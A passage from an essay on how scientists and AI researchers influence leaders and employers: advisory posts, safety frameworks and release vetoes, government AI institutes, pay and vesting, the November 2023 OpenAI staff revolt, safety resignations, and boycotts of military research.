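Congress had funded the science office, but this did not save it. Nixon's plan to abolish it would take effect unless Congress objected within 60 days, and Stever was almost shocked at how little Congress said. In 1976 Congress passed a law creating a new White House science office, which gave scientists a channel to the president again but could not make a president listen to them.

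### How ideas outlasted the posts

The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" in a 1992 article. He meant a network of professionals who are recognised as experts on some question and who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. A group of physicists and strategists who believed that missile defences would speed up the arms race, and who wanted a treaty to limit those defences, would qualify, but physicists in general would not, because they disagree about policy.

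Emanuel Adler described this group in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). Around 1960, scientists and strategists at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, developed a new theory of arms control. They thought the superpowers could make war less likely by agreeing to keep their forces stable, even if neither disarmed. Each side had to be sure it could strike back after an attack, so defending cities against missiles might be dangerous because it would threaten the other side's ability to retaliate.

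Adler traces how these ideas spread. Members published books and articles, took jobs in the Kennedy administration and taught people who later entered government. They also met Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings on nuclear weapons. In 1967 McNamara argued against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected the idea that defending one's people could be wrong. Five years later the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty limiting each side to two missile defence sites.

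By the time Nixon abolished the science committee, he had already signed a treaty based on an argument its members had been making for years. But Adler's account does not show that the experts caused the treaty. Both governments wanted to save money, and Nixon wanted better relations with Moscow. Adler himself says that politicians select which expert ideas to adopt. The experts had a detailed proposal ready when the leaders found one useful, which did not require them to be in office at the time.

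### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific commitment of resources to safety researchers. It announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and study models, and without it a safety team can do little more than write about the problem.

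The wording gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing work for those four years, the promise would come to 20 units. OpenAI could provide 5 units a year, or 1 unit a year for three years and 17 in the fourth. If its total supply later grew to 1,000 units, the same 20 would be only 2% of it. The Superalignment team also could not claim all of the promised compute, because OpenAI had promised it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which it expected many teams to contribute.

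Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. One source said nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous and some had reason to resent the company, but Leike also said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

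The team depended heavily on Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never went back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the compute shortage then got worse, because nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for its share, though one said the problem had existed from the beginning. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

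The promise had lasted just over ten months. On the even schedule, safety work should have received about 4 of the 20 units by then. On the late schedule, it should have received less than 1, so an outsider could not have proved a breach from the announcement alone. If the company had promised a stated number of chips every quarter and published the figures, the researchers could have made a specific complaint before the team collapsed.

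There is a case for the reorganisation. OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into its wider research division instead of isolating them. Holmes took that argument seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model may affect it more than one in a separate team. But she also has to compete with them for hardware, under managers whose main task may be to finish the model.

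By a former employee's count, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term dangers of AI at OpenAI remained by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI later dissolved a second group, its AGI Readiness team. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified at a trial in May 2026 that she heard the news at the end of 2024 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI let team members look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left.

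### Ethics staff and the people they have to persuade

The Superalignment team did research, but many companies also employ people to improve the ethics of particular products. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed about 25 of these employees at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The interviewees had trouble getting attention when everyone else was working towards a product launch. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent team reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that the ethics staff relied on.

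In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics or had recently done so, including engineers, managers and researchers. These staff often got companies to adopt standard documents, review steps and reusable tools, but product decisions often changed little because the ethics staff had no authority over the product. They were most successful when they could present a change as a way to comply with regulation or improve quality. Concerns about harm to society that they couldn't present in either way usually didn't lead to changes.

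*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) found that product managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders. Earlier studies had described them as the gatekeepers whom ethics staff have to persuade. The findings come from 25 interviews and a survey of 303 product managers. They could review their own work or protect private data without much support, but they needed backing from above to delay a product or conduct an audit. Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed or the company had clear principles. The managers reported on their own behaviour, so that figure may partly reflect a general tendency to describe their companies favourably.

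None of the three studies represents frontier AI companies well. Many of the interviewees worked on ordinary software, and somebody who builds a hiring tool has different problems from somebody who tests whether a model can help people make biological weapons. But all three studies found that ethics staff have to rely on somebody else's authority, whether a regulator's, a customer's or a senior executive's.

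### Who can stop a release or a training run

Frontier AI companies have written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release. The rules give safety staff a formal role in the decision, but executives or directors have the final say.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets up a Safety Advisory Group of staff who review evidence of a model's dangers but can only recommend what to do. The company's leaders appoint the group. The chief executive, or someone he names, decides whether to release the model. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. An outside expert, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, chairs that committee. He told the Associated Press in 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever halted a release.

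Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as updated in September 2025, requires a written argument that a model is safe enough if the model reaches a listed level of dangerous ability. Internal governance bodies must accept the argument before the model's general release. An earlier version of the framework named the councils that might do this, including the AGI Safety Council, led by company co-founder Shane Legg. Legg is a technical expert, but he is also one of the research leaders whose views are hard to separate from management's.

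Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required approval from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer for both training and release. Formally, this requirement came closest to giving an expert a veto. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a physicist, co-founder and one of the seven people who share the special voting stock. Researchers without such a post could report breaches of the policy and supply the evidence that Kaplan and Amodei relied on, but they could not block a training run themselves.

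The rules still gave these researchers some influence. Since 2023 Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. A researcher who found a safeguard inadequate could point to the pledge, and her managers would have to answer her evidence or admit to breaking their own policy.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that tests for dangerous abilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow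 to act. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

The argument about competitors is reasonable if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and a pause would not persuade any of them to follow. But any company in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all did, none would ever stop. The change also weakened the position of staff who want a pause. They now have to show both that the safeguards are inadequate and that Anthropic is far enough ahead, and executives know much more than they do about the size of the company's lead.

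Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's board could approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without a new law or a competitor's consent. Published reports may partly make up for the lost pledge because outsiders can check them, but an outsider who finds a problem cannot order the company to stop.

### Government AI institutes

Governments that want to assess a model's dangers themselves need people who can test it and a company that will let them. Britain set up a taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute hired Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. It needed outside experts because few civil servants knew how to examine a frontier model, and it had to recruit them on salaries far below what the companies paid.

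The institute also depends on the companies to give it access voluntarily, and it cannot forbid a release. If its staff demand too much, a company can offer less time with the next model or fewer details about how it works. In return for access, the institute can offer testing informed by government specialists on weapons and cyberattacks, including people with secret knowledge that no company can lawfully buy. A company may also want to tell customers that a government has tested its model.

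The United States set up its own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before and after release. Its position proved insecure soon after Donald Trump took office. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. News reports that month said that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recent hires, which alarmed the institute's staff, most of whom had been hired recently. In June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security and American competitiveness.

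Britain also renamed its institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and narrowed its work towards crime and national security. Its experts kept more of their influence. Later that year Leung became the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave her the kind of direct access that Killian had to Eisenhower. That access comes with her post, so a new prime minister could end it even if the institute stayed open.

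### When experts speak outside their field

Advisory posts are based on the assumption that leaders should listen to technical experts, but some people think governments already listen to them too much. Mittelsteadt (2023), a computer scientist and policy researcher, argues in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that technologists understand how AI works but have no special knowledge of its effects on wages, copyright or schools. He counts only four people with nontechnical backgrounds among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee.

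Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that Congress created to plan a shared national supply of computing power for researchers. The law required its members to be technical experts. Their 104-page report included detailed plans for running the service but, by his count, gave two paragraphs to whether the cost of computing kept people out of AI research, which was the problem the service was meant to solve. He thinks this was a question for economists and that cost was not a serious barrier in most cases. His claim about cost is doubtful for anyone who wants to train a frontier model, but the task force should still have investigated the question.

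Mittelsteadt concedes the main objection to his argument, that governments usually have too little technical knowledge. In a survey he cites, 87% of federal leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources, and half of agencies reported that a lack of expertise had already caused AI projects to fail. He wants to keep technologists on the bodies that advise on AI and add economists, lawyers and other specialists.

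Another reply is that technical facts can settle a political argument. If decoys would defeat a missile defence, the country's desire for one hardly matters. But it becomes a problem when experts use their standing on a technical question to win a different argument. Opponents of the ABM had both technical and strategic objections, and over time they relied more on the technical ones, apparently hoping to persuade members of Congress who did not share their views on the arms race. Teller and the other scientists on Laird's list went further by giving their support as eminent physicists without answering the technical objections.

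Something similar can happen with AI. A safety researcher's finding that users can easily get around a safeguard deserves a lot of weight, because she has tested it and most other people cannot. Her view that society should give up a useful model to avoid a small chance of disaster also deserves a hearing, but the views of an economist or a patient waiting for a new drug may deserve one just as much. Leaders can ask experts to separate their technical findings from their views on policy, and can put the same technical question to people who disagree about the policy. Experts can also decline to answer. Detlev Bronk, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences and the fourth scientist the senators invited from Laird's list, asked to be excused because he did not think he was qualified to give an opinion.

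## Quitting and threatening to quit

Advisers have influence only while a leader is willing to listen, but researchers can quit without anyone's permission, and a company that can't easily replace them has reason to fear it. The largest such threat so far came in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff said they might leave unless their chief executive was reinstated. They got him back within two days. No group of that size has yet threatened to leave unless a company became more careful.

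### What companies pay for researchers

Advertised salaries are the best-documented part of the market. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* gives base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers at Anthropic, which had more than 600 open jobs in the autumn of 2026. These engineers also receive shares.

Pay figures for the most sought-after researchers are closer to rumour. The highest packages in 2024 were reportedly about $10 million (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who had just moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, called the idea that they had received such bonuses "fake news". Altman had a motive to make Meta's recruits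 look mercenary, and the recruits had a motive to deny it. People can also honestly give very different figures for the same package when it is paid in shares over several years.

*Why the AI Race Hinges on Elite Talent* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, points out that large companies also acquire start-ups' teams to build up their own research. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The payments also covered licences or shares, so they overstate the value of the people alone.

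The deals did not buy much loyalty. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Shazeer left Google again in 2026, this time for OpenAI, and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Several of the researchers Meta had recruited for Wang's group soon quit. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year.

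Nearly everyone in these stories is a capabilities researcher. Safety researchers can change employers too, but nobody has published comparable figures for them. A $100 million offer to someone who makes models more capable is weak evidence of what a company would give up to keep someone who tests them.

The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff over two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI. These estimates predate the moves of 2026 and include many people who are not researchers.

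More recently, the investor Paul Kedrosky put median tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Rapid hiring is enough to explain this figure, so it isn't cause for alarm. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees to 5,300 in 21 months. At a steady rate, that means doubling about every eight and a half months, so half the staff would have joined within that time even if nobody had ever left.

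### What a researcher gives up by leaving

AI companies give researchers much of their pay in shares that "vest", meaning that employees earn them gradually by staying. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $8 million that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after two years, she forfeits half of them, worth $4 million at the original price or $16 million if the price has quadrupled. Quitting therefore costs the most at the fastest-growing companies, where a researcher who fears the speed of development may most want to leave.

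Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares, required both four years of service and a stock-market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. By IBTimes UK's figures, about $50 billion of the $98 billion in employee options outstanding in mid-2026 had vested, so holders could still lose about $48 billion by leaving. Anthropic had already arranged a sale in April in which current and former employees and other shareholders sold about $4.7 billion of stock.

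An expected stock market listing gives employees a reason to wait before quitting, but its effect on the threat to quit is less clear once it happens. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and a "lock-up" agreement limits when insiders can sell their shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives a schedule running from the first day of trading until after the company's results for the second quarter of 2027. The lock-up covers former employees as well as current ones, so it delays their money whether or not they resign, and only the vesting rules penalize them for leaving.

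A listing may therefore make it easier for early employees to quit, since they can sell their shares and live on the proceeds, while newer staff would still forfeit most of theirs by leaving. On the day trading began, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many would leave, but it is too soon to know. AFP reported in *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (Boursorama, 2026) that most of one former researcher's colleagues had just become multimillionaires, but nobody outside the company can check this because the prospectus does not disclose individual holdings.

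Vesting discourages researchers from resigning in protest more than it discourages them from joining a rival. A rival can replace the shares a researcher forfeits, but if she resigns over safety and goes to a university or a charity, nobody makes up the loss. This may be why so many researchers change companies but so few leave the industry.

Shares can also discourage people from quitting even if they don't want the money for themselves. An employee who plans to give her fortune to charity will have less to donate if she leaves early. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so staff who have made pledges also stand to lose a little power.

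Executives worry about the opposite problem, that staff will care only about their shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission, a source told Axios. The company reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, though candidates can easily guess the right answer.

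### Five days in November 2023

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business and had a duty to the company's mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. Two of the board's six members were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

- **Friday 17 November.** The other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard only just before the public did. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that night.
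- **Saturday 18 November.** Investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board began talking to him. An executive told staff in a memo that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything about the company's safety practices.
- **Sunday 19 November.** Altman came to the office on a visitor's badge to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Just before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.
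- **Monday 20 November.** More than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter telling the board to reinstate the two men and resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they might join the new group at Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. By the evening more than 700 had signed, and the final share was about 95%. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.
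- **Tuesday 21 November.** Microsoft's technology chief said publicly that the company would match the pay of anyone who came. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board made up of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo.

### Why the threat worked

Almost everybody at OpenAI signed, so the directors faced losing practically the whole workforce, including the interim chief executive they had appointed on Friday and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. The hypothetical company with a hundred researchers, by contrast, would have been better off losing 18 of them than accepting a costly policy. Legal control of OpenAI would have been worth little to its directors if nobody was left to run its models.

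Staff could also have moved to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and already had extensive rights to its technology, so a team could have resumed much of its work there. This spared each signer the usual fear of leaving in a group too small to matter and ending up without a job.

People usually have financial reasons not to quit, but that week OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to threaten to. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so employees stood to lose a great deal if they accepted the board's decision, and signing the letter gave them a chance to save the sale.

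The staff's demand for Altman's return was also simple. The board could meet it at once, everyone could see whether it had, and it gave power to someone who would protect what the staff had won. By contrast, staff who ask for outside testing of future models have to trust the company to keep its word for years.

It is less certain that most signers would have left. Business Insider later reported that many had not wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. The directors could not know how many were bluffing, and losing even half the signers would probably have crippled the company.

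Investors had also been pushing for Altman's return since Saturday, and Microsoft could have made the job very difficult for any successor. But the board resisted that pressure on Sunday, when it appointed Shear, and gave way a day after the staff letter. The letter and Microsoft's offer probably depended on each other. The threat to quit would have been much less believable without the offer, and Microsoft would have gained only two executives if other staff had been unwilling to join them.

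The board that lost was meant to keep OpenAI to its mission. According to Lazzaro, Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". Taylor and Summers replied that they had found him "highly forthcoming". A law firm reviewing the matter for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

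The employees had a reasonable complaint, because the directors had given them almost no reasons. But that also meant the employees overruled the board without knowing what the directors knew. Any board that wants to stop a profitable release now has to consider that staff who would profit from it might overrule the board too. Directors could prepare by explaining their reasons early and finding allies among the staff, but they cannot make people stay.

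### Leaving without a demand

In most of the best-known departures over safety, people instead left one by one or in small groups, usually after losing arguments inside the company, and did not offer to stay in return for a particular change.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei played a part. OpenAI made no known concession to keep them and went on selling access to its models.

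Anthropic's founders had their larger effect through competition. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within nine months. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". But the British government was asking companies for such policies at the same time, so Anthropic's example was only one reason to write them. The founders also created another strong competitor to OpenAI, which gave both companies a reason to move faster. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". It's hard to say whether the founding made AI safer overall, because that depends on how OpenAI would have behaved if those seven people had stayed.

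In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned within hours of each other. The team had struggled to get computing power, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic, a rival, where he continued the research in what Lazzaro describes as an almost identical role.

That spring OpenAI dropped the terms that had stopped former staff from criticising it, and two weeks after the resignations it created a board committee on safety and security. Altman sat on the committee until September, when he left and it became more independent. The resignations probably hastened these changes, but the company was also being criticised for the terms and for a ChatGPT voice that resembled the actress Scarlett Johansson's. The changes did not restore the team, and OpenAI released a new kind of model, o1, that same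 September.

Jacob Coxon, by contrast, was a capabilities researcher who had spent three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal article. He resigned on 8 September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

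That made him easier to believe, since he no longer gained from a higher Anthropic valuation. But he still held OpenAI shares. In November he called them "blood money" but said he liked money, and after people mocked him he promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations (The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026)).

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners. In his post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives at length in Turkish, he was hopeful that American companies could agree on a pace. He also suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which no single employer could have granted to keep him.

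The post had more than 115 million views within two days. Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic then publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The Irish Times reported that Altman told OpenAI employees at a meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Members of Congress, including Senators Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for investigations.

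The warning was not new. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%. Earlier in 2026, a safety researcher had left Anthropic for poetry, warning that the world was in danger, and drew far less reaction. Coxon spoke after the Hugging Face attack in July, when reporters and politicians were already alarmed and both companies had paused some training. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, add that chief executives' calls for a slowdown also increased public attention. Coxon probably turned existing private worry into public argument sooner than would otherwise have happened.

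Changes at Anthropic are harder to credit to Coxon. The company later agreed to give METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems (Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). But that followed a commitment in Amodei's essay, and Amodei already favoured slowing down. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, the company still treated AI systems that improve AI systems as central to its business. On the day its shares began trading, Coxon stood outside its headquarters with more than a hundred protesters who wanted to ban such systems. He told AFP that only political action would slow the companies down.

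### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) began with a puzzle about the Nigerian state railway, which did not improve even after lorries took much of its business. Hirschman argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained most loudly if they had stayed, were the first to switch to lorries. Their departure did not force the railway to change because the state covered its losses, and the customers who remained put up with the poor service.

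AI companies can lose their critics in the same way. In the hypothetical company from earlier, 25 researchers won outside testing by threatening to leave, because losing them would cost the company 13.4 and the testing only 10. Suppose instead that ten of the 25 had quit one at a time over the previous year, and the company had replaced them with equally skilled people who don't mind the policy. Only 15 would then leave over a refusal, at a cost of 7.8, so the company would do better to refuse. The ten gave up their jobs, and their departures left too few critics for the threat to win outside testing.

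Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had left before November 2023, and about half of the people working on long-term dangers had left by August 2024. After each wave of departures, fewer people remained to object to the next decision. But the earlier departures are too simple an explanation for the outcome of November 2023, since Sutskever, who was as worried about advanced AI as anyone there, also signed the letter.

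Hirschman argued that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave. Managers can ignore someone with no alternative, but they also learn nothing useful from someone who leaves without a word. Voice works best when members can leave and would do so if necessary, but first give the organisation time to respond. In his account, loyalty provides that delay. He also described the boycott as a mixture of exit and voice, because customers stay away for a stated reason and promise to return if the firm changes. The OpenAI letter came close to this. A researcher also uses both exit and voice when she tells her managers what would keep her there, and by when, but once she has resigned in a long post, she can only use voice publicly.

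In a 1993 article, he described a case in which leaving strengthened protest. He had expected emigration to weaken opposition in East Germany, but in the summer and autumn of 1989 so many people fled through neighbouring countries that those who remained took to the streets, some of them chanting that they were staying. The departures showed them that others felt the same way and that the government was losing control. Coxon's resignation seems to have had a similar, smaller effect on his colleagues, since Hubinger and Marks could have said the same things a month earlier but spoke only after he resigned.

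A researcher who leaves an AI company still lives in a world with dangerous AI, whereas a customer who leaves a bad railway no longer has to put up with its service. Hirschman noticed this difference with public goods and public evils, such as a country's foreign policy. A person who cannot escape the consequences of an organization's actions is choosing whether to argue from inside the organization or from outside it.

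### Whether to stay

People who worry about AI disagree sharply over which of these is better, and the dispute has grown more bitter since September 2026.

One reason to stay is that the company would hire somebody else, who might do the work almost as well and care less about the danger. This argument is persuasive for an ordinary engineer, but it is hard to reconcile with the sums companies pay for leading capabilities researchers. It also weakens a claim to influence inside the company, because managers have little reason to make concessions to someone they can easily replace. The person best placed to bargain from inside is also the one whose departure would slow the work most. Anthropic applies the same argument to a whole company when it reasons that a less responsible developer would take its place.

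Staff who stay can see plans early, find faults in safeguards and argue before a decision is final. Hubinger's and Marks's statements were persuasive largely because both were still on staff. Staying may also let someone do safety research that needs the newest models, which are hard to get access to outside the laboratories. But it is hard to know when staying has stopped working. Hirschman wrote about American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. The worse the policy became, the more each could believe that his restraining influence was needed. President Johnson got used to them, and greeted one as "Mr Stop-the-Bombing". A safety researcher could end up in the same position, consulted at every meeting but usually overruled. To guard against this, she could write down in advance what would make her leave, and show it to a friend who works elsewhere.

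Critics of staying also say that respected safety researchers improve the company's reputation. Their presence reassures regulators and helps recruit idealistic graduates, including some who will go on to make models more capable. If their work makes the models safer, the company has earned some of that reputation. The criticism is much stronger when the company publicises a safety team but denies it resources, as OpenAI did with Superalignment.

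Resigning is easier for outsiders to understand than influence inside an organisation. A journalist can confirm that a researcher left and what she gave up, but would find it nearly impossible to verify that she won an argument in a meeting. A former employee can also speak more freely and start her own organisation. But the public effect depends on timing and luck, and it probably fades with repetition. Most researchers who quit will not reach 115 million people. If someone was preventing harm in her job and nobody notices her resignation, leaving has made things slightly worse.

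Some propose a middle course in which experts stay but refuse work they think is harmful, leaving the company to decide whether to fire them. Firing a respected colleague for following her conscience would upset the others. But the company can avoid that by moving her to a harmless project and waiting, and outsiders would have trouble telling a principled refusal from poor performance.

Another argument against encouraging worried people to apply for jobs at these companies is economic. The expert in the earlier example could earn $3 million a year elsewhere. She and the company make $10 million a year together, and the company would make $5 million without her, so an equal split of the $2 million surplus gave her $4 million in pay. If she also believes the job lets her reduce the danger from AI, and values this at $2 million a year, the surplus grows to $4 million. Her half brings her total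 to $5 million, but $2 million of that is satisfaction, so her pay falls to $3 million. She is better off than before, but the company has captured half the value she puts on doing good. She would also lose more by leaving, which weakens her threats to quit. If many people like her apply, the company can also replace her more cheaply.

The main reply to this argument is that companies compete for her. If a rival offers a safety job that she values just as highly, her outside option rises from $3 million to $5 million, and her pay goes back up to $4 million. Leike's quick move to Anthropic suggests that at least the best-known safety researchers have such offers. But a rival's offer protects her pay more reliably than it protects any policy she cares about. If every company that could employ her is racing, she can choose the one that treats her best, but none of her options would slow the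 race.

These arguments favour different choices for different people. A capabilities researcher who thinks the next model is too dangerous to build has a weak case for staying to build it, unless she uses the time to organise others or bargain for a specific change. A safety researcher has a much stronger case for staying if she has real access and her managers act on her findings. Both would have more leverage if they agreed on a demand with their colleagues before anybody resigned. Coxon had already left when he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions".

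## Refusing military work

Some technical staff stay in their jobs but bargain over one use of their work, often a military one, by refusing to help with it. Their refusal has little effect if somebody else will supply the same technology.

Suppose an army values a company's AI model at 10 if it can use the model for anything, and at 8 if the company forbids one use. If no other model is available, the army should accept the limit, because 8 is better than nothing. But if a rival offers a slightly worse model without limits, which the army values at 9, the army should buy that one. The first company then loses a customer, the army gets 9 instead of 10, and the forbidden use goes ahead. The two companies could get the army to accept the limit if both insisted on it, but the rival would have to give up a contract.

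A joint refusal gets harder as the number of suppliers grows. If each supplier independently has a 90% chance of holding out, there is an 81% chance that two suppliers both hold out, but only a 48% chance that seven all do.

### The Star Wars boycott

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon had billions of dollars to spend. Its critics called it Star Wars. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. By the spring of 1986 about 6,500 professors, researchers and graduate students in science and engineering had signed, including more than half of the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments.

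The boycott did little to deprive SDI of researchers. Most of the programme's money went to defence companies and government laboratories, and it still received more university proposals than it could fund. Researchers in fields that SDI was unlikely to fund also gave up little by signing.

The organisers had a better chance of damaging the programme's credibility than its research, because SDI's science office could replace a physicist's work more easily than her department's reputation. They argued that a professor who took SDI money would lend her university's name to a project of doubtful scientific value while its managers were seeking support in Congress. James Ionson, the head of the science office, had openly said that research at a place like MIT would give him something to sell to Congress.

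Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, but it was also worried about the budget deficit and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A 1987 study by the American Physical Society probably weakened the technical case for SDI more than the boycott did. Its authors had access to classified information, and some worked at weapons laboratories. They concluded that even judging whether beam weapons could work would take a decade or more of research.

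David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy and had no objection to military work, resigned from a Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) computing panel in 1985. He argued that nobody could trust the system's software because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Because his objection was technical, it was harder to dismiss as political than a pledge was.

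### Project Maven

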